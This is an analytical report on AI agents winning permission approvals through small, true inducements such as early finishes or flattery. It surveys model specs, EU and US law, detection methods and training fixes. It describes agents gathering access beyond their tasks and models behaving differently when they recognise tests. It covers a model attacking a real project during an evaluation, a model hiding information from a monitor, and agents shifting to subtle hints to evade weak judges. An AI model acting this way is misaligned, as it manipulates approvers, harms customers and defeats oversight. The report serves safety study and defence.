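Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows appeals to a person's emotions or self-interest only when they are "accurate and relevant". The remark about finishing early is accurate, and it's relevant to whether the engineer would enjoy approving the request, but not to whether the access is safe. The rule therefore forbids the remark if "relevant" means relevant to the merits of the request, but allows it if relevance to the person's interests is enough.

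The stricter reading fits better with another of Anthropic's tests, under which influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing is a warning sign. An agent would find it hard to add, "I mention your evening because people approve more often when I do." But a model that picked up the phrase in training may not know why it uses it, in which case it could not disclose the reason.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". An offer of saved time is one such situation. One of the Model Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to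 understand, choose and act for themselves.

The most relevant passage of OpenAI's Model Spec warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user would respond to "overlooked consequences" or to a chance to think again. For example, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model can mention this possible regret, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

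For the database request, the agent would have to do more than leave out the early finish. It should point out that the access would let it delete orders, and perhaps that read-only access until Friday would be enough, then let the engineer choose. But the passage is about serving users well, so "approval" there means a user's satisfaction, not permission. It also concerns what the user might regret, whereas here the customers have the most to regret and would have to rely on OpenAI's separate value of minimising harm for protection.

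OpenAI's firmest commitments also have a gap. In the previous edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let its models "be used for" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines are unchanged. "Be used for" most naturally describes people misusing a model, and less clearly covers a model that has learned a manipulative habit nobody asked for.

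Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI now lets users explicitly override its rule on controlling side effects. An engineer might then be able to waive a protection that mostly benefits customers, although the model's other rules about harm would still apply. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. A case in which an agent truthfully mentions the time an action would save would be a more useful example than most.

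OpenAI is clearer about flattery. According to Newsroom America, users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document that aims to keep people in meaningful control. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the code would forbid models to use "deceptive, collusive or self-reinforcing mechanisms to evade human oversight".

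An agent that politely asks for permission isn't obviously evading oversight. But lasting access reduces later oversight, and one could fairly describe a permission that removes the need for further permissions as self-reinforcing. Microsoft's lawyers may have had something different in mind, such as a model that interferes with its own training.

The draft's rule on scope deals better with the database request. It requires models to stay within what their operators ask for and not expand their own goals, and it applies the same limits to any agents they delegate work to. The rule would prohibit the excessive access but not the offer, so it would not stop an agent from promising an early finish in return for access it needed.

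Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft when it opened the public consultation. The company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it from 2027.

### European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

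The requirement that the decision be changed closely resembles the working test for inducement, but the other requirements are harder to meet. A true remark about an early finish leaves the engineer as well informed as before, and most approvals do no serious damage. The harm can fall on people other than the approver, so the loss of a database of customers' orders might qualify, but a regulator would still need to show that serious harm was reasonably likely. According to the act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the provider need not have intended the harm, and ordinary lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not manipulative in themselves.

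The act's other duties apply mainly to high-risk systems. One is to design these systems so that their human overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, which is the closest the act comes to addressing approval fatigue. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The EU has also delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, the duties probably won't apply to an agent that repairs billing reports.

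The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets stricter rules for consent to the use of personal data. Consent must be "freely given", and people must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without suffering for it. Regulators must take "utmost account" of whether a company offers a service only to people who consent to data use that the service doesn't need. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepts in its 2020 guidelines on consent that companies may offer some incentives but must be able to show that people still chose freely.

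The GDPR therefore covers a small, true benefit when someone gives up their own data for it. Jenkins and colleagues list this exchange of sensitive information for convenience among the emerging threats from agents. In the database case, however, the data belong to customers, and the engineer can't consent on their behalf, just as the MIT students couldn't consent for the friends whose addresses they gave away for pizza. The customers' best protection is the GDPR's separate rule that companies must limit personal data to what is necessary. That rule would count against permanent access to the whole database even if the agent had offered nothing.

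Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is the EU's most direct rule on dark patterns. It prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The practices it lists for future guidance include making one choice more prominent and asking again after a person has already chosen, both of which also occur in permission prompts. But the act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, and a coding agent inside a company does neither. Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers.

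The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill some of these gaps. The European Commission consulted the public on it between July and October 2025, on topics including dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Companies have no duties under it yet, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before it can become law. As a consumer law, it would be more likely to help the hobbyist than the engineer, who is acting for an employer.

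### American law

The United States has no general federal law on inducing consent. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices, as it did over Amazon Prime, but a true offer isn't deceptive unless it creates a false impression. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The engineer can avoid the injury by refusing, but the customers can't. Their complaint would be that the company protected their data badly, and the FTC has brought many such cases without needing to ask why an employee agreed to something.

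California's privacy law lets companies pay people for their data, but an agreement obtained through dark patterns does not count as consent. A business can therefore offer a resident $5 for their shopping history, as long as it doesn't hide the button for refusing. Like the GDPR, the law deals with people's control over their own data.

Laws against commercial bribery fit the engineer's position much better. In New York, it is a crime to offer an employee "any benefit" without the employer's consent, with intent to influence how the employee handles the employer's affairs. The basic offence applies however small the benefit is, and whether or not the employee is confused, tired or short of information. The employer's consent matters here for the same reason as in the ethical argument.

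It is hard to identify an offender, because the law applies to people and companies, and an agent is neither. A human contractor who promised to write the engineer's incident report in return for the access could be committing a crime in New York, but an agent that made the same promise could not. The agent's developer could be guilty only if the developer intended to influence the engineer, which would be hard to show if the agent's habit of making such offers was an unintended result of training. As Jenkins and colleagues observe, a working agent may also combine a model, software and tools from several companies, so it may be unclear whose offer it was.

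## How to detect approvals obtained by inducement

A company can rarely tell from a single approval whether a small benefit swayed the approver. Over hundreds of requests, it can measure how often its agents offer benefits and how much the offers raise the approval rate. The most convincing method is to add an offer to some requests at random and compare their approval rate with that of the rest, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment on an agent's permission requests. Existing tests of AI manipulation mostly look for fear, guilt and pressure, so an agent that relied on favours and praise could pass them.

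### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues. The paper reports nine experiments, with 10,101 people in total, that tested whether the company's Gemini 3 Pro model could change people's beliefs and actions. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. The paper defines manipulation as influencing a decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening someone's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

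The researchers measured propensity and efficacy separately. They calculated propensity as the share of the model's responses that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues. They estimated efficacy by comparing the beliefs and behaviour of people who talked to the model with those of people who didn't.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a 100-point scale. About a third then read cards that mostly argued for one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use the cues. In the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone and didn't direct it to use the cues. Everyone then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by donating part of a bonus payment.

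The researchers counted cues only in the public policy conversations. The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses when told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. An ordinary assistant has no covert goal, so its rate should be lower. In simulated conversations where the model only had to help someone decide, the rate was 1.9%.

The table shows the odds that people switched to the side the model favoured, compared with the odds for people who read the cards. A value of 1 means no difference.

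| Subject | Model told to use cues | Model with only a covert goal |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Public policy | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Health | 1.42 | 0.79 |

In finance, 65% of people switched after talking to the model that was told to use cues, 62% after talking to the one with only a covert goal, and 35% after reading the cards. Some of the gap between the models and the cards may be ordinary persuasion, because only people talking to a model could ask about technical details.

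How often the model used cues did not consistently predict its success. When told to use them in conversations about public policy, it did so more than three times as often, but not significantly more people switched. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned another group. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting.

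The eight cues were:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning another group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around someone
- casting doubt on someone's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The list of eight includes neither flattery nor genuine rewards. A false promise counts only if the model can't ensure the reward and the reward is highly unlikely to arrive. "You can finish early if you approve" is true, so it would not count as any of the eight. An agent that always delivered what it offered could win many approvals and still have a propensity score near zero. But the researchers' definition of manipulation might cover such an offer, because the offer can exploit present bias.

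The list draws on an earlier, broader one in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). That paper lists praise and sycophancy among the ways a model can build trust, and "illusions of reward" among its manipulative strategies. Akbulut and colleagues chose the eight cues after consulting outside experts about the greatest threats to people's ability to deliberate.

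That choice suits the study's purpose. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind was simulating the misuse of AI in high-stakes settings and plans to study agents later. King also warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. DarkBench doesn't cover compliance-buying offers either, so a test for them would need its own list of cues.

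### Reading requests for benefits

The most direct method is to read what agents write when they ask for permission. A reviewer needs the request, the conversation before it and a description of what happens if the approver agrees or refuses. The reviewer looks for benefits that the approver gets only by agreeing and that don't make the action better. The share of requests that mention such a benefit measures the agent's propensity to offer inducements.

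A company with thousands of requests a day would need an AI model to read most of them. Akbulut and colleagues used one to find their eight cues, and it was correct on 94.8% of clear examples. On a harder set with many borderline cases, it matched human raters only 57.3% of the time.

The human raters may have been partly at fault. Outside experts who labelled a small sample of the harder cases agreed slightly more with the AI judge (0.15) than with non-experts (−0.05), but both scores are poor on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Judging inducements is probably at least as hard, because the judge must also decide which benefits are relevant to the merits.

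Even a good judge raises many false alarms when inducements are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests contain an inducement. A judge that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 would flag 180 requests with an inducement and 490 without one, so only 27% of its flags would be correct.

The company can still estimate the overall rate if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake:

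estimated rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%, which is correct. But if the company wrongly believed that the false alarm rate was 6%, it would estimate about 0.8%. It would therefore need to check the judge against a large set of requests that people had labelled carefully.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to detect models cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used examples that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. It treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. A company could use the same method to detect inducements, particularly indirect ones such as "this would take care of the rest of your evening".

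In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second model that reads a conversation as it happens and privately warns the user if it detects manipulation, but can't block anything. In one of four scenarios, a coding agent with a hidden goal tried to get access to the user's entire home directory, the folder that holds their personal files.

In an experiment with 120 participants, those without a warden made the choice the manipulative agent wanted 65.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for those with one. In the home directory scenario, the warden reduced the agent's success by 39 percentage points. The warden was a weaker model than the agent it monitored, so a company might not need its most expensive model as a warden. But the agent could use any tactic, and the experiment doesn't show how well the warden would detect a truthful offer to save someone time.

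The warden's warnings also did harm when the agent had no hidden goal, making people 8.6 points less likely to make the appropriate choice. In a hiring scenario, the warden often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user. False alarms did less harm in the home directory scenario, where people usually responded by offering something narrower, such as uploading a particular file.

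A judge could wrongly flag many honest requests for permission. An agent may mention time because a backup will take ten minutes, or because the user asked about "Always", which does end the prompts. Flagging every mention of time would make honest agents look bad, so the labelled set should include plenty of these cases. It should also include harmless warmth, since an agent can thank an engineer for a good question without trying to win approval.

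Reviewers can't tell from reading an approval request whether an offered benefit led the person to approve it. They also miss benefits the text doesn't mention, such as an "Always" button that users already know will stop the prompts.

### Randomising the mention of a benefit

To test whether an offer makes approval more likely, a company can have software add a line such as "You can finish early if you approve" to a random selection of similar requests and record all the answers. The line's effect is the approval rate with it minus the approval rate without it.

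Suppose a company does this with 1,000 requests in each group, and engineers approve 90% of those with the line and 84% of those without it. (These numbers are invented.) The difference is 6 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is:

√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 3.1 to 8.9 points. Zero is well outside this range, so the line almost certainly raised approvals. With only 100 requests in each group, the interval would run from about −3 to 15 points, and the company couldn't tell whether the line had any effect.

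The result is an average, so it can't show which approvals the line obtained. Engineers approved 900 requests with the line and would have approved about 840 without it. If the line put nobody off, it won about 60 approvals. If it put some engineers off, it won more than that, but at most about 160, the number of requests they would have refused without it.

The chance that a given approval depended on the line is therefore between 7% (60 of 900) and 18% (160 of 900), ignoring sampling error. That may justify changing how the agent writes its requests, but it would be a poor reason to accuse an engineer of trading an approval for a benefit, or to revoke one permission and leave the rest.

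The two groups must also get the same information about the merits of the request. If the added line were "With this access I can correct the customers' bills tonight," more engineers might approve, and they might be right to, because correcting the bills is a reason for the action. Saving two hours of work could benefit both the company and the engineer. To separate these benefits, both versions could state that the access would save two hours of work, and only one could add that the engineer would get to leave early. The risks, scope and expiry date should be identical in both.

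Any added friendly sentence might make a request look more complete, so a third group could receive requests with an irrelevant line of the same length. Requests that include praise need a separate group because praise may have a different effect from saved time.

Randomising whether the line appears measures the effect of mentioning a benefit, which can be much smaller than the effect of the benefit itself. Engineers who don't see the line still know they can go home once the work is done. To measure the attraction of fewer prompts, the company would have to change the product for some people, for example by letting "Never" end the prompts as "Always" does.

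It also matters which requests gain approval. If 100 of the 1,000 requests in each group were unsafe, the 60 extra approvals might all be for safe requests that nervous engineers had been refusing, or they might all be for unsafe ones. The company should know in advance which requests are unsafe, as Anthropic did when it planted dangerous commands among ordinary prompts, and calculate the effect on them separately. Approving an unsafe request during the test shouldn't do any damage.

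The standard error above is valid only if the answers are independent, and they probably aren't if the same few engineers give all of them. Suppose the company assigned each engineer to one version, with ten engineers in each group answering 100 requests each. If only 5% of the variation in answers came from some engineers approving more readily than others, the interval would widen to about −1 to 13 points. The company could instead randomise each request, so that every engineer sees both versions, but an offer in one request might then affect the engineer's answer to a later one.

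Yan's experiment with a simulated agent is a partial precedent because its prompts described each action without recommending approval. Adding a benefit to half of those prompts would be a small change to the experiment.

### Asking again without the benefit

A working test for inducement is whether the approver would have agreed on the merits alone. A company can approximate this test by removing the offer and any praise from the request and having someone judge it again. This person needs the facts that were available at the time, including the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps. That requires good records, and the software practitioners who spoke to Salerno and colleagues already wanted lasting records of what an agent had accessed.

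Suppose uninvolved reviewers examine 200 approvals that followed an offer and 200 that didn't, and would have refused 25% of the first group and 15% of the second. Careful people often disagree about borderline requests, so we should expect some refusals in both groups. The useful figure is the difference between the groups, which is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 18.

Even this difference could be misleading if the agent chose when to make an offer. It might offer benefits mainly when its requests were weak, and reviewers would then reject more of those approvals even if the offers had persuaded nobody. Reviewing approvals from the randomised experiment would avoid this problem, because chance would determine which requests came with an offer.

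The company could also ask the original approver again. If someone approved a request at five o'clock on Thursday but would refuse an identical one for the following Thursday, present bias is a likely explanation. But people may defend a decision simply because they made it, and an engineer who knowingly traded the customers' safety for a free evening has an obvious reason not to admit it.

Flattery is a particular problem for this method. In Chan and Sengupta's coupon experiment, people favoured the flattering store more often after three days than immediately. An engineer who approved a request after a compliment might feel just as favourable towards the agent a few days later. Reviewers who never saw the compliment would not have this problem.

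Reviewers who weren't offered the benefit may also differ from the original approver in other ways. A reviewer with plenty of time will probably find more faults than an engineer with a deadline, whether or not anyone offered the engineer anything. Giving both the same amount of time would make the comparison fairer. A reviewer from another team may also refuse a reasonable request because they don't know the system.

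Reviewers should not know what happened after the approval. Users rated Claude lower when they already regretted what they had done, and an engineer who has since lost a database will naturally say they should have refused. A careless approval may also do no damage, so a good outcome isn't evidence that the engineer judged the request on its merits.

### Checking whether authority outgrows the work

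The fourth method compares the access an agent has collected with the access its tasks require. The company needs a record of each permission's date, scope and expiry, and a description of each task. The method works even if no one saved the agent's messages.

The baseline is the principle of least privilege, under which software gets only the resources it needs to do its job. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool, which has no need to read private emails. An invented record might look like this:

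| | Week 1 | Week 8 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions the tasks required | 4 | 5 | 1.25 times |
| Permissions the agent held | 5 | 17 | 3.4 times |
| Permissions held but not required | 1 | 12 | 12 times |

The agent's permissions grew 2.7 times as much as its needs (3.4 ÷ 1.25), and by week 8 it held 12 permissions it didn't need.

A simple count gives equal weight to permission to read a test file and permission to delete customers' orders. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that documentation separate classes of action such as read-only inspection, reversible edits, messages to outsiders, payments and changes that are difficult to undo. A company could count unnecessary permissions by class and look first at those that allow the most damage. The paper also recommends that permissions name the people they affect as well as the resources. Access to a shared calendar,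 for example, doesn't automatically give an agent authority to cancel someone else's meeting, and a log that recorded only "calendar access" wouldn't show that kind of overreach.

Unnecessary permissions often have innocent causes, such as approval fatigue or a failure to remove old permissions. The 12 in the table could have come from an agent that never offered anyone a benefit, so the company would have to read the requests to find out why people approved them.

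Comparing permissions over time can help to narrow down the cause. If unnecessary permissions began to rise the week the company switched to a new model, while the prompts and workload stayed the same, the way the new model asks for permission is a plausible cause. If they rose equally for every model after the buttons were redesigned, the redesign is the more likely cause.

The record can also show no violation when something is wrong. Several permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result, as in the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues. Salerno and colleagues found that agents can respect their permissions but still go beyond the task. The company should decide which permissions a task requires before the agent starts. If it assumed that the agent needed every permission it used, an agent that used all its permissions would never seem to have too many.

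### Which method finds which offer

The four methods detect different things. The table assumes that the engineer grants more access than the task requires.

| What the agent or interface does | Reading requests | Randomising a mention | Fresh reviewers | Permission logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request mentions an early finish | Finds the offer | Measures its average effect | Find the weak approval | Show the extra access |
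| The agent writes the engineer's incident report a week before asking | Misses it, unless the reader sees the earlier week | Misses it, unless the company randomises the favour | Find the weak approval | Show the extra access |
| "Always" ends the prompts, and the agent doesn't mention this | Misses it | Misses it | Find the weak approval | Show the extra access |

Fresh reviewers and permission logs can reveal bad approvals regardless of cause, so neither can establish that a benefit was responsible. A company with limited time could use the logs to decide which teams to examine, have fresh reviewers check a sample of those teams' approvals, and save the randomised experiment for an offer its agents actually make. Reading takes few enough resources to do all the time, though its results are only as good as the judge's labels.

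### Agents that recognise a test

Before releasing a model, a developer will usually want to know whether it offers inducements, and will have to test for this in an artificial setting. The model may recognise the test and behave differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that test results can then fail to reflect real behaviour. Some recognition may be unavoidable when a test involves a high-stakes task that nobody would currently give to a model. Permission requests are easier to test realistically, because agents make them often and testers can copy real ones.

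The evidence on how much it matters whether an agent recognizes a test is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to impress the testers. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially. Naming the wrong objective had the opposite effect to naming the right one.

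A newer model did react to a general warning. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only dropped from 57% to 53%. The results come from a few days' work on one deliberately tempting task, and peralice calls them very tentative. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

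Developers don't always report how a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by cheema (2026), Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

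These findings are a reason to keep the purpose of an inducement test out of its instructions, file names and scoring notes. If a model inferred that the testers were counting its offers, it could stop making them during the test, and the testers wouldn't learn how it behaves in actual use.

Testers can also use what OpenAI calls deployment simulation, in which a new model continues conversations that began with real users and graders look for known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that the realistic context seems to make models much less likely to recognise a test. The method can miss behaviour that is rare in current use. *How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published in December 2026, combines it with fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* identifies realistic tool results as a central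 challenge. To simulate the database request, testers would need a believable database as well as a believable engineer.

After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of UK AISI's tests, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when a model thinks the situation isn't real. By the same reasoning, an agent that offers a favour for access in a test has shown that it can make such offers, even if it thought the test wasn't real. If an agent makes no offer, that may be only because it recognised the test.

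Monitoring real work avoids some of these problems, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

The randomised experiment is less exposed to this problem than the other methods. When software inserts the line about finishing early, the agent doesn't choose whether to make the offer, so it can't hide the line's effect by behaving well. But the engineers might recognise the test and read more carefully than usual. The company could tell staff that it sometimes tests permission requests, but not when, and run the experiment long enough for them to return to their usual habits.

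## How to penalise and prevent inducement

A developer that can detect inducements can penalise them during training. But a weak detector needs a large penalty, which also penalises agents that ask honestly. Developers can also collect feedback differently, and companies can change who approves requests and when. Nobody seems to have tested these measures on agents that offer people benefits in exchange for permission. Most of the evidence comes from shopping advice, small games and simulated errands.

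### How large the penalty must be

Suppose an approved request earns an agent V points in training, and an offer raises the chance of approval by Δp. The offer then gains the agent ΔpV points on average. Suppose also that a detector flags a request containing an offer with probability q and an honest request with probability f, and that each flag costs F points. Training favours the honest request when the extra penalties for offers outweigh the gain from extra approvals:

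(q − f)F > ΔpV

For example, suppose an offer raises the approval rate by 6 percentage points, as in the invented experiment in the previous section, and each approval is worth 10 points. The agent then gains 0.6 points on average by making the offer. If the detector flags 10% of offers and 2% of honest requests, the penalty per flag, F, must be above 0.6 ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) = 7.5 points, or three quarters of the reward for an approval.

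At that level, false alarms lower the score of an honest request by 0.15 points on average. Even this small loss can change what agents write. Suppose an agent mentions that a backup takes ten minutes, and this raises the approval rate by 1 percentage point and the false alarm rate by 2. The agent gains 0.1 points from the extra approvals and loses 0.15 from the extra false alarms, so it learns in training to leave out a fact the engineer could have used.

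Improving the detector takes far fewer points from honest requests than raising the penalty does. With the judge from the previous section, which caught 90% of inducements and wrongly flagged 5% of other requests, a penalty of just over 0.7 points would be enough, and honest requests would lose less than 0.04 points on average. If a detector flags both kinds of request equally often, no penalty of any size will work.

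*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a similar penalty for agreeing with users' false beliefs. This is the smallest penalty that stops reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from making a model more sycophantic, while changing the result of training as little as possible in other ways. It would not remove any sycophancy the model already had, and it works only if the developer can tell when an answer endorses a false belief. It is probably harder to tell that a true remark about someone's evening has no bearing on a request's merits.

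### What a penalty can teach by mistake

Experiments on sycophancy show that a penalty can also suppress useful behaviour. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason, then tested whether the models would still correct a wrong answer when given good evidence.

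Training a model to keep its correct answers often makes it less likely to correct its wrong ones. On a set of fact-checking questions, the training made Llama-3.1-8B abandon correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also made the model correct wrong answers 48.9 to 53.7 points less often, depending on how the researchers presented the evidence. On questions about obscure people and things, the same model improved in both respects. Training on both goals at once helped, but it still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

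An agent that developers penalise for mentioning benefits might stop mentioning time at all, even when an engineer asks how long a job will take. Developers could check for this by measuring how often the agent still gives relevant facts, as well as how often it makes offers.

A penalty can also lead an agent to replace obvious offers with subtle ones. Suppose the 90% judge flags open offers well, but flags hints such as "this would take care of the rest of your evening" no more often than honest requests. Suppose also that a hint raises approvals by 4 percentage points and each flag deducts 1 point of reward. An open offer gains 0.6 points from added approvals but loses 0.85 more to flags than an honest request does, while a hint gains 0.4 and loses nothing extra, so open offers become rarer and hints more common. The share of flagged requests falls, and the developer may conclude that the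 problem is nearly solved. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they filtered harmful conversations out of the training data and their model learned from the borderline cases that remained.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loans using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. The model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one, and the monitor almost never flagged this.

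The penalty does not seem to have caused the hiding, though. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a monitor that flags nothing can still miss a problem, but weaker evidence that penalties cause models to hide the problem. A sensible precaution is to keep a second detector out of training and use it only to check the results.

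### Feedback after the consequences

A developer can ask people for ratings after they have seen what their decisions led to, instead of penalising offers. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and *Position* (2026) notes that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and find them hard to turn into frequent training signals. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences instead, which they call hindsight simulation.

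The main test used a shopping chatbot. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can learn about the products only by asking the chatbot, and then buys something or leaves. A separate language model simulates what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing this outcome. In the comparison version, the evaluator rates the conversation before seeing any outcome. A language model played the customers and evaluators during training.

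Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the real value of the purchases, and one chatbot falsely claimed that products had 8K resolution. The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
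| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. People rated the two chatbots about equally at first, so nobody could have chosen the better one from those ratings.

The improvement came largely from more truthful answers, which are less relevant to inducement. After training only on shopping, the hindsight model also did better on a general test for made-up facts, averaging 0.50 against the original model's 0.44. On a sycophancy test where lower scores are better, it improved only from 0.685 to 0.667.

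The rating formula from the section on training helps explain why hindsight only partly corrects ratings. An evaluator who has seen the loss no longer guesses its size or discounts it for being in the future. But the rating still includes the evaluator's own benefit (b) and counts only the share of the loss that the evaluator cares about (s). An engineer who enjoyed the free evening and cares little about the customers might give the request a high rating even after seeing the lost orders. Somebody who did not stand to gain a free evening should therefore rate the request.

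Simulations can also miss rare disasters. If a permission has a 2% chance of causing one, on average 49 of every 50 simulated outcomes will look fine. Ratings across many simulations would still reflect that risk, but the developer would need a very large number of them to detect a risk of one in 10,000. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

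In a related approach, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) uses a reward model that predicts several user behaviours at several later times instead of a single positive reaction. The developer can decide which of these behaviours count against the agent. For permissions, the reward model could predict whether the engineer will revoke the access within a week.

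### Approval that looks ahead

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit for an action if it leads to rewards later, even if nobody understands why it worked. With MONA, the agent gets credit only for:

immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the action

The overseer must judge whether the action looks useful for the rest of the task before seeing what happens. Training therefore relies on the overseer's foresight and gives the agent no reason to set up a later reward that the overseer doesn't expect.

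Suppose an agent writes an engineer's overdue incident report on Monday and asks for database access a week later. If the favour makes approval more likely, ordinary training over the whole period would give the report some of the credit for the approval. Under MONA, the report earns credit only if it looks useful on Monday. The agent may still write the report, but training doesn't teach it to write reports to win permissions.

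Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, which earned high scores for poor code. With MONA, it earned lower scores but wrote better code, according to separate tests. In the loan experiment, MONA removed the hidden use of nationality.

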